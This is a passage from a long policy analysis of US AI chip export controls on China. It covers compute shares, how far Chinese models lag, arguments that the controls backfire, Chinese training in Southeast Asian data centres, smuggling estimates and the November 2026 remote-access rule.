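Allen expects the controls to give the United States "a meaningful, though far from permanent, edge". Whether that edge justifies the controls' drawbacks depends on what anyone can do with the extra time. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, probably the best open-weight model at the time. According to a joint US and British government assessment, which Chris McGuire describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, it was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Six months is long enough for a software company to use the stronger model to find and fix many of the flaws in its software before anyone can download an equivalent, but it is much less useful against a weapons programme that takes ten years.

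The controls may also help American developers directly. Nvidia could sell every leading chip it could get made, so chips sold to China would, Allen argues, have left fewer for other customers, most of them American. The argument is weaker for chips Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20s it had to write off in 2025.

How long the delay lasts depends heavily on how many chips Washington allows through. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual exports were far smaller, partly because Beijing also restricted them.

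### How much of the world's compute China has

Pilz and colleagues collected public records of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's best. The dataset covers 10–20% of global capacity, although they thought the split between countries was broadly representative.

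Epoch AI has since used company accounts, sales estimates and customs records to cover more of the market. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by the company that owns them, and its *Geopolitics of AI* includes October 2026 estimates of which countries the chips ended up in.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
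| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Ownership of leading AI chips, end of 2025 | Over 70%, for the five largest US cloud and internet companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

These rows measure different things, so they do not show China's share falling and then recovering. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Google's chips equalled about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, so China's 5% equalled about 1 million H100s. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling would raise China's share to about 8%, still far below Google's.

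The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China appears to be growing. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the October estimates. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

Export controls did not cause all of this. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and American companies then began spending heavily on data centres. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With unrestricted access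 to Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies would have bought more, but probably not seven times more. But Allen points out that leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres before the controls, and some of the later difference in spending may exist because Chinese companies had less to buy.

### Chinese developers on the chip shortage

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, a gap that Allen attributes to the H800's disadvantage against the H100. If Chinese and American developers otherwise improved at the 13.8-fold annual rate, that gap would put the Chinese developers three to six months behind.

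Others have described a shortage of compute for research. An article in the Egypt Independent quotes Lin, of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as saying that American companies were putting "massive compute" into the next generation, "whereas we are relatively stretched thin". In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo said that Chinese developers could not get enough domestic chips to fill the gap.

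Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages are useful evidence because companies rarely advertise a weakness, although an executive might also want to encourage government support or explain away a disappointing model. The complaints do not show how much the controls slow Chinese developers, since American developers complain of shortages too. OpenAI had to limit the use of its GPT-4.5 model in 2025 because it lacked chips.

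### How far Chinese models are behind

In July 2026, McGuire estimated that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones. In November, Dan Wang estimated a lag of six to nine months and a roughly sevenfold difference in compute in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A sevenfold difference would by itself produce a slightly longer lag, of nine to twelve months. Smuggling, renting chips abroad and copying from American models could explain the shorter lag, but national compute totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any one lab has.

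Other measures make the gap look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the performance difference at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. The AI Index figures reproduced in *US vs China* show a gap of 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, also describes the gap on key benchmarks as having narrowed dramatically in 2025. A small score gap doesn't rule out a time lag. If most of a test's questions are easy for both countries' models, the scores will be close even when the weaker model fails at difficult work that the stronger one could do half a year ago. But a fall this large while the controls were in force still needs explaining.

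The lag has barely changed when measured in time. Allen's comparison of DeepSeek with the best American models of mid-2024 implies that DeepSeek was already about half a year behind in January 2025. He predicted then that the largest effects of the controls were still to come, but nearly two years later, these rough estimates of the lag do not clearly show them.

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report of 29 November that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen through 2027 as Chinese companies lose access to Nvidia chips and American labs restrict distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so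 expensive. Two days earlier, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, no longer than the top of Wang's range. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from that of the restrictions on distillation.

### What would refute the argument

Distillation seriously undermines the idea that having more compute keeps a lab ahead. An American lab pays for the experiments and training to build a model, and a Chinese lab can then recover part of the result by sending it millions of queries. McGuire thinks this replaces only some of the training process, so the copier still needs many chips. Allen is more worried, and compares the worst case to a drug industry without patents, where research is very expensive and copying is cheap. If copying became good enough, more American compute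 would speed up both sides.

Supporters also assume that reaching a capability first matters more than being first to use it widely. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints. Xiang thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical models affordable. A six-month lag would matter less to a factory owner choosing a cheap model than to an intelligence agency.

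Supporters of the controls risk reading every outcome as evidence for them, by blaming leaks if the gap narrows and crediting the controls if it widens. In February 2025 Lin and Heim could reasonably say that the controls needed more time, since DeepSeek still relied on chips it had bought legally. That argument gets weaker as time passes, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that, according to US officials, more recent models, including DeepSeek's V4, were trained on banned chips.

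The clearest refutation of this argument would be a Chinese lab that matched the best American models for a year or more with a small fraction of their compute, no smuggled or rented foreign chips and no distillation. The argument would also be weaker if Chinese methods kept improving faster than American ones and American labs could not adopt them, or if China's lag did not grow after its share of compute had verifiably fallen for several years. If the controls led China's chip industry to catch up sooner than it would have without them, that would undo the delay even if the rest of the argument were right.

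## The case that restrictions strengthen the developers they target

Many critics of the chip controls accept that the controls have left Chinese companies with fewer good chips. They think the shortage will pass, and that China's efforts to escape it will make China a stronger competitor to the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, has argued this for years. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), ITIF's Daniel Castro concedes that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse technology, but adds that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

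Nvidia's public statements have helped critics of export controls. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, on how near China was to the United States in 2025: "We're very, very close." Nvidia has a reason to talk up its Chinese rivals, because it wants permission to sell in China and would gain directly from looser controls.

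### How lost sales could build a rival

The first part of the argument is that export controls pushed Chinese companies toward local chip suppliers. A company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely had little reason to risk switching to a local supplier, especially if its engineers had written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The controls cut off the best chips and made the rest risky to rely on, because Washington might ban a chip a year after allowing it, as it did with the H20. Castro argues that nobody can build a billion-dollar business on such an uncertain supply. Chinese buyers therefore turned to Huawei, which expanded its research and production.

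*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, partly supports this step. It covers Chinese companies that the US government had put on trade lists, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. American companies generally need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, and the government usually refuses. Compared with other Chinese companies, the listed ones lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. But the study counts business relationships, so it can't show whether the new suppliers' products were as good as the American ones. Some of the business also went to companies in other countries. Those that already supplied the listed companies saw their revenue rise, and the effect was stronger in countries allied with the United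 States.

Restrictions that help Huawei may not help Chinese AI developers. A developer that has to buy a worse chip from Huawei is in effect paying for Huawei to learn to make better ones. The developer benefits only if Huawei's chips eventually become better or cheaper than the ones Nvidia would have sold it.

Scarcity also gives developers a reason to get more out of each chip. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that limits on hardware become less effective as software improves, and point to the Chinese company Tencent, which trained a large model on H20s while they were still legal. They also expect chipmakers to keep designing products just under each new limit, because the Chinese market is too valuable to give up. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that more of the progress in AI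 now comes from better algorithms and model designs, so chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

ITIF argues that restrictions also hurt the restricting country's own industry. The American market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, it says, so a company shut out of China has less to spend on research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* points out that in 2022, the same year Congress set aside more than $52 billion to strengthen the American chip industry, the government began to cut that industry off from some of its customers.

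Finally, critics expect other countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. ITIF warned in spring 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would push them to do so, but the rule never took effect. The licence requirement of November 2026 is a better test. According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the five added countries are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. A data-centre company in São Paulo that is unwilling to wait for an American licence could turn to Huawei, if Huawei has chips to spare. It is too early to know whether many will. Castro also mentions that people download new Chinese AI models more than those of any other country, but downloaded models can run on Nvidia's chips, so this is weak evidence of who will sell the hardware.

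Few of these critics want to abolish all restrictions. ITIF supports the controls on chipmaking machines, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Chatham House wants several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. A ban on machines also guarantees customers for Chinese toolmakers, but ITIF argues that the machines are much harder to replace than the chips, at least in the near term. ITIF and supporters of the chip controls therefore disagree mainly about how long China needs to replace each product.

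### What American suppliers lost

Crosignani and colleagues also measured the losses of US suppliers. They followed these companies for three years before and three years after a Chinese customer first went on a trade list, and compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Operating profit dropped by a quarter of its average level.

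Besides losing the listed customers, the suppliers ended relationships with other Chinese companies and took on fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared being held liable if a buyer resold their goods to a listed company. After three years, they had not made up the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

In the 20 days after a listing, the average affected supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than expected given the wider market's movements, a loss of $857 million. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied this loss by the 156 suppliers in their sample to get a total of about $130 billion.

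These are careful estimates, though one choice may push them upwards. Crosignani and colleagues left 17 of the 156 suppliers out of the revenue and employment figures because a later listing of the same customer had hurt the supplier's shares more than the first. They report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included. A bigger limitation for the backfire argument is that the study does not measure research spending. Capital spending, the closest measure it includes, did not fall significantly. The company accounts also end in 2022, so they cover very little of the period since the broad chip controls began.

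Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS in November 2024, examines the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. Schumacher used their earnings calls to identify which companies each restriction had affected. He then compared their spending on research and development (R&D) and their patent filings in the two years before and after the restriction.

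| Restriction | R&D, affected companies | R&D, other companies | Patents, affected companies | Patents, other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) suggests on this basis that the controls strengthened the companies, but Schumacher does not go that far. The October 2022 rule applied to the chips that AI data centres need, and demand for those chips rose sharply soon afterwards. The companies most exposed to the rule therefore also stood to gain the most from the AI boom, and a comparison with other chip companies cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the boom. Schumacher's choice of companies may also make the results look better than they were, because he used the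 index as it stood in September 2024, and companies that had shrunk badly might have dropped out by then.

His study makes it hard to defend one version of the revenue argument, that the controls deprived these companies of research money. If they had, the companies' R&D spending would probably not have risen by two thirds.

Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. When Washington restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Those losses were serious at the time, but Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, so an $8 billion loss would now be about 7% of a quarter's sales. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in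 the next quarter, assuming none from China.

Nvidia does not seem short of money for research. Its operating expenses, which include R&D, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion a quarter. In the same quarter it spent about three times as much, $28.1 billion, on dividends and share buybacks. New products have not obviously slowed down. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), the largest cloud companies brought its latest system into production in about a month, half the time the previous one took.

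The controls may still have cost Nvidia money, since it might have earned even more with China open. Losing a market can also discourage research, even in a company with plenty of cash, because each invention has fewer buyers. This is Acemoglu's market size effect, and it should matter more for companies that depend heavily on China than for Nvidia today. Castro worries most about a slower effect. Every programmer who learns Huawei's software instead of CUDA makes American chips a little less useful, and this might not show up in a company's revenue for years.

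In ITIF's own forecast, most of the chip sales that American companies would lose in China go at first to companies in friendly countries, not to Chinese ones. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a sudden end to all American chip sales to China, which is far more drastic than the actual controls. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain about $62 billion between them, and companies in mainland China only $9 billion. If the model is roughly right, the lost sales would hurt American suppliers but do much less to strengthen Huawei. The gains to companies in friendly countries also explain why Washington wants allies to adopt the same controls.

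### Failure, backfire and long-run cost

The New York Fed study is often used to prove more than it can. *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024), a bne IntelliNews news article, reports the study's findings, most of which concern American suppliers' losses. A policy can be expensive for American companies and still slow China down. The headline nearly equates failing with backfiring, but they need different evidence, and neither settles whether the controls will be worth their cost in the long run.

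Chatham House cites DeepSeek's models and the advanced phone that Huawei released in 2023, which show that the controls did not stop Chinese progress. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, replies that officials designed them to "slow, shrink, and degrade" that progress. If the controls had failed to do so, Chinese developers would have done about as well as they would have with unrestricted chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

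Castro makes the stronger claim that the controls caused progress by convincing Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient. He says Huawei executives have openly acknowledged this. Their statements are some evidence for the claim, but Huawei also benefits if Washington believes the controls are pointless.

The timing of China's state investment in chips gives less support to Castro's argument. ITIF reports that the Chinese government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first came eight years before the broad US chip controls. The increase in 2024 may be a response to them, but the 2019 fund was already much larger than the 2014 fund. In a published exchange on export controls, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS point out that the government's "Made in China 2025" plan also predates the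 controls, and argue that the relevant question is whether China would have advanced faster or slower without them.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing different kinds of chip. If Chinese investment and quality had followed similar trends across several kinds before 2022, then risen faster in those Washington restricted, the controls would be a likely cause. Crosignani and colleagues cite work by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei that found US controls gave Chinese innovation some boost. The size of that boost remains unclear. Even Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study who took the critics' side in the CSIS exchange, wrote in *Back & Forth 5* that there was "little to no empirical evidence" on the size of such effects.

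One can reject both of those claims and still think the controls are a mistake. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* accepts that the controls held China back at first, but suggests that within a few years the damage to American industry may harm US security more than the controls help it. That forecast depends on how much the controls set China back now, how much sooner they make it self-sufficient, and how heavily the early years are weighed against later ones.

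Suppose the controls deprive Chinese developers of 100,000 chips a year for five years. If Chinese factories that grew faster because of the controls then supply 50,000 more chips a year than they otherwise would have, the developers need another ten years to make up the loss. If the factories supply an extra 250,000 a year, they need only two. Someone who thinks the next five years will decide who leads in AI might accept either outcome, but someone who expects the contest to last decades might not.

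Loosening the controls might not recover much of what American suppliers lost. Castro writes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington allowed it, and in 2026 Beijing held up deliveries of Nvidia's H200. If the controls created that attitude, Washington can't undo the damage by issuing licences. But if Beijing would have shut out American chips anyway once it had a tolerable substitute, the controls deprived Nvidia of a few years of sales in a market it was going to lose. The critics' long-run forecast would look much stronger if Huawei began to win customers on price and quality in countries where Nvidia had never needed a licence.

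## How much Chinese model training moved to data centres abroad

Chinese developers that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could use Huawei's instead, or rent Nvidia's in another company's data centre outside China. US law mostly permitted such rentals until November 2026, and during those years companies built data centres in Southeast Asia very quickly. Chinese demand was certainly part of this boom, and critics of the controls sometimes treat all of it as leakage. However, most published figures measure megawatts or dollars, not who used the chips or why they used them there.

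### Why renting was mostly lawful

The licence requirements covered chips sent to China and, from late 2023, chips supplied to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. Neither requirement applied to a Malaysian data-centre company, so it could buy the chips without a licence, install them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to a customer in Beijing.

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the legal basis for training Chinese models abroad to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau said that the export regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, years before the first large language models were trained.

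However, in May 2025 the bureau warned data centres that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Renting servers can be close to buying them. A Chinese company that picks the servers, commits to paying for them before they arrive and is their only user for five years has most of what an owner would have. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau made "contestable assertions" in November 2026 about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users, so lawyers may still argue over some past deals.

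### Training abroad and inference at home

Training is easier to move abroad than inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, but the cluster can be thousands of kilometres from the model's users. The developer sends its data to the cluster, trains for weeks or months and copies the weights home. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 40 minutes.

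Chatbot users want quick replies, so it helps to run the model near them. A developer can also spread inference over many small groups of chips, including older Nvidia chips and Chinese ones. A Chinese company that can rent stronger Nvidia chips abroad therefore has good reason to train on those and serve Chinese users from weaker chips at home.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Its unnamed sources said that training abroad had increased since April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. This is better evidence of displacement than the growth of the region's data centres because it links the change to a particular restriction. The newspaper described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China, having stockpiled Nvidia chips there before the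 bans. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad also kept some training in the country.

### The boom in Johor

In late 2023, customers had contracts for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. That figure has since passed 2,300 megawatts.

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 2.3 gigawatts of contracted capacity could in principle power about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. But contracted capacity includes unfinished buildings, and many of the finished ones contain ordinary servers that store files or run websites.

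Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies used in Johor depend heavily on their share of its data centre capacity. If their AI work took up a tenth of the contracted capacity, it would have used the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s. If it took up half, the figure would be about 820,000, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Both shares are consistent with the capacity totals, so the totals aren't enough to determine whether renting or smuggling gave Chinese developers more computing power.

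Johor's data-centre industry would have grown a great deal even without chip controls. Singapore was the region's main data-centre hub, but it is short of land and electricity and stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Johor had land and electricity within a few kilometres of Singapore's network connections. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle each announced investments of at least $2 billion in Malaysia. They could use Nvidia's chips at home, so US controls on China do not explain these investments. ByteDance also needs servers in the region for its many TikTok users there.

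Still, Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, predicted that US restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing at both existing and new data centres in the region, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park, 2026). He expected Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too. His prediction suggests that Chinese customers are a significant part of the business.

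Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are a poor measure of how much Chinese model training moved abroad. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore, and some commentators suspected that much of the hardware had gone to China. But Nvidia breaks down revenue by where customers receive their invoices, and many multinationals handle invoices for other countries in Singapore. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its total revenue. Nvidia said in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore. Delivery addresses would be a better guide, but they do not show who later rents the chips or whether someone moves them elsewhere.

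### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

The most prominent allegation about a particular model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules. The GB300 is from the Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200 and which the US government bars companies from selling to Chinese buyers.

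Kratsios's statement contains two claims with different legal implications. If Moonshot bought the servers without a licence, the sale broke the 2023 rule, wherever the servers were. If it only rented time on a Thai company's GB300s, this was probably lawful in July 2026, unless one of the exceptions applied. Kratsios also did not say definitively that Moonshot had used the chips for training.

He also accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model but presented no evidence that the model's outputs had gone into K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Li (2026) reported the next day in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that the US government was investigating both matters. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*.

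China rejected the US accusations and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China's response addresses the charge of copying, but not where Moonshot trained K3 or on which chips.

If the White House is right about Thailand, K3 would be a fairly clear case of displacement. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up with much less business in Southeast Asia than ByteDance, so it probably would not have trained there if it could have bought GB300s for use in China. The case would also suggest that an American restriction can move the training of a leading model without preventing its release. But the public evidence so far is mostly one official's statement, so a count of Chinese models trained abroad should list K3 as an alleged case.

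### Smuggling estimates and legal outcomes

Smuggled chips end up in China itself, so they have to be considered separately from rented ones. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Many of the newer ones would be worth several H100s, so this estimate is probably well above Epoch AI's central one, though it also covers most of another year.

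Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, partly because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues accept that many of these are ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary ones, so they infer that many of the others contain AI chips. They put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

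The price evidence is fairly persuasive for Malaysia and Indonesia. It is weaker for servers that reach China through the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source of re-exported chips. Nvidia could legally send H200s to China by that route in 2026, so anyone estimating smuggling from these statistics has to subtract the licensed sales.

Prices inside China suggest that smuggling falls far short of replacing the chips that the controls block. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. They record an August agreement for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, another Blackwell product, in the western city of Qingyang. The rent was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was 350% more than the usual American price.

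If banned chips were easy to get, competition would have pushed that price down. But this is only one contract, and Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence. These servers cannot have trained K3, because Moonshot had already released it. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covered 256 chips, too few to train a model of that size in a reasonable time.

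Prosecutions have dealt with a tiny part of the estimated trade. In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a US case over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia. The men were not charged with breaking US export law.

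Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, is a much larger case. Johnson cites reports that one of its executives helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four US agencies had wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed said on 15 November that it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

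By 25 November the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). The listing restricts what suppliers may send them but is not a finding of guilt. Megaspeed also rents out computing power from its own data centres, so even the full $12 billion would not measure smuggling. Chinese customers may have lawfully used some of those chips in data centres abroad, and customers with no connection to China may have used others.

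### Washington's response

Congress tried to address chip renting before the Commerce Department did. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give the department clear authority to control foreigners' use of restricted chips over a network, much as it controls exports. It had not become law by early December.

In November 2026, customers rushed to reserve computing capacity abroad as tighter controls came to look likely. The Commerce Department published its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports about his connection to Megaspeed, which had added to the pressure on the department. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence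 Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

The rule contains two main licence requirements for advanced chips.

| | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Five higher-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Overseas data centres in any country | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
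| When a licence is necessary | The supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Any export to these countries, or transfer within them |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports |

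"Large amounts" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that the AI Diffusion Rule also used, at one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. Even at full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments, small models and some inference, but they can no longer rent enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

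The rule applies according to where the customer has its headquarters, not where the data centre is. A data centre in Malaysia or Germany therefore needs a licence for chips if it will provide that much computing power to a company from Shanghai. Press accounts differ on who the rule covers. Johnson describes restrictions on data centres in countries under an arms embargo, which would have missed nearly all the renting that prompted the rule.

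Under the rule, the 90-day period applies to data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before publication. Johnson instead writes that it applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". A separate clause allows some shipments already in transit to be completed, by 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

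Strictly, the licence requirement still applies to the chips, though AIAIAI.FYI also describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows about the centre's Chinese customers, and a data centre that takes on such customers later needs one too. Wiley interprets the rule as narrowing the bureau's 2009 position without completely overturning it.

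The distinction matters most for existing data centres. The threat of losing future chips is serious for a company that plans to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. The Remote Access Security Act would give the US government more direct power over companies that already have enough chips.

Suppliers reacted before any licence decisions could have had much effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre companies with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of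 delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. Delayed orders may still go ahead once buyers have licences, so this total is not a measure of lost computing power.

The governments of the five countries also have a reason to act, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it was looking for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia had required permits for moving American AI chips out of the country since July 2025. On 12 November 2026, a few days before the new rule appeared, Malaysia announced that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to Park.

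### Measuring the leakage rate

Contracted megawatts are too crude to calculate a leakage rate for training abroad. The most useful data would be each customer's hours of chip time, split between training, inference and recommender systems, and the location of its headquarters.

Data centres have this information but rarely publish it. The new rule could give the US government a much better count of lawful Chinese renting than anyone has had so far, because existing data centres must apply for licences by February to keep large Chinese customers. The count would miss data centres that drop these customers instead of applying.

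Even a good count would not show what the customers would have done without the controls. One could estimate this by comparing Chinese and other foreign companies in Johor, starting before October 2023, when Washington blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Both groups could use Johor's land and electricity, but only the Chinese companies had lost access to chips at home. If Chinese companies' rentals of restricted chips grew much faster than those of other foreign companies, while rentals of ordinary servers grew at a similar rate in both groups, the controls would be the most likely reason. The comparison would be less reliable if Chinese companies had also decided to expand faster abroad for commercial reasons.

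The November 2026 rule offers another test. If data centres in Johor lose most of their Chinese customers and are left half empty, that would show that Chinese demand was large, but not that the controls created it, since the rule also stops Chinese companies from renting chips they would have wanted in Malaysia anyway. If other customers quickly take over the space at similar rents, the boom probably depended less on China than critics thought. Conditions before the autumn are the better baseline for comparison, because the November rush made demand look unusually high just before the rule took effect.

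### Where the capacity could go next

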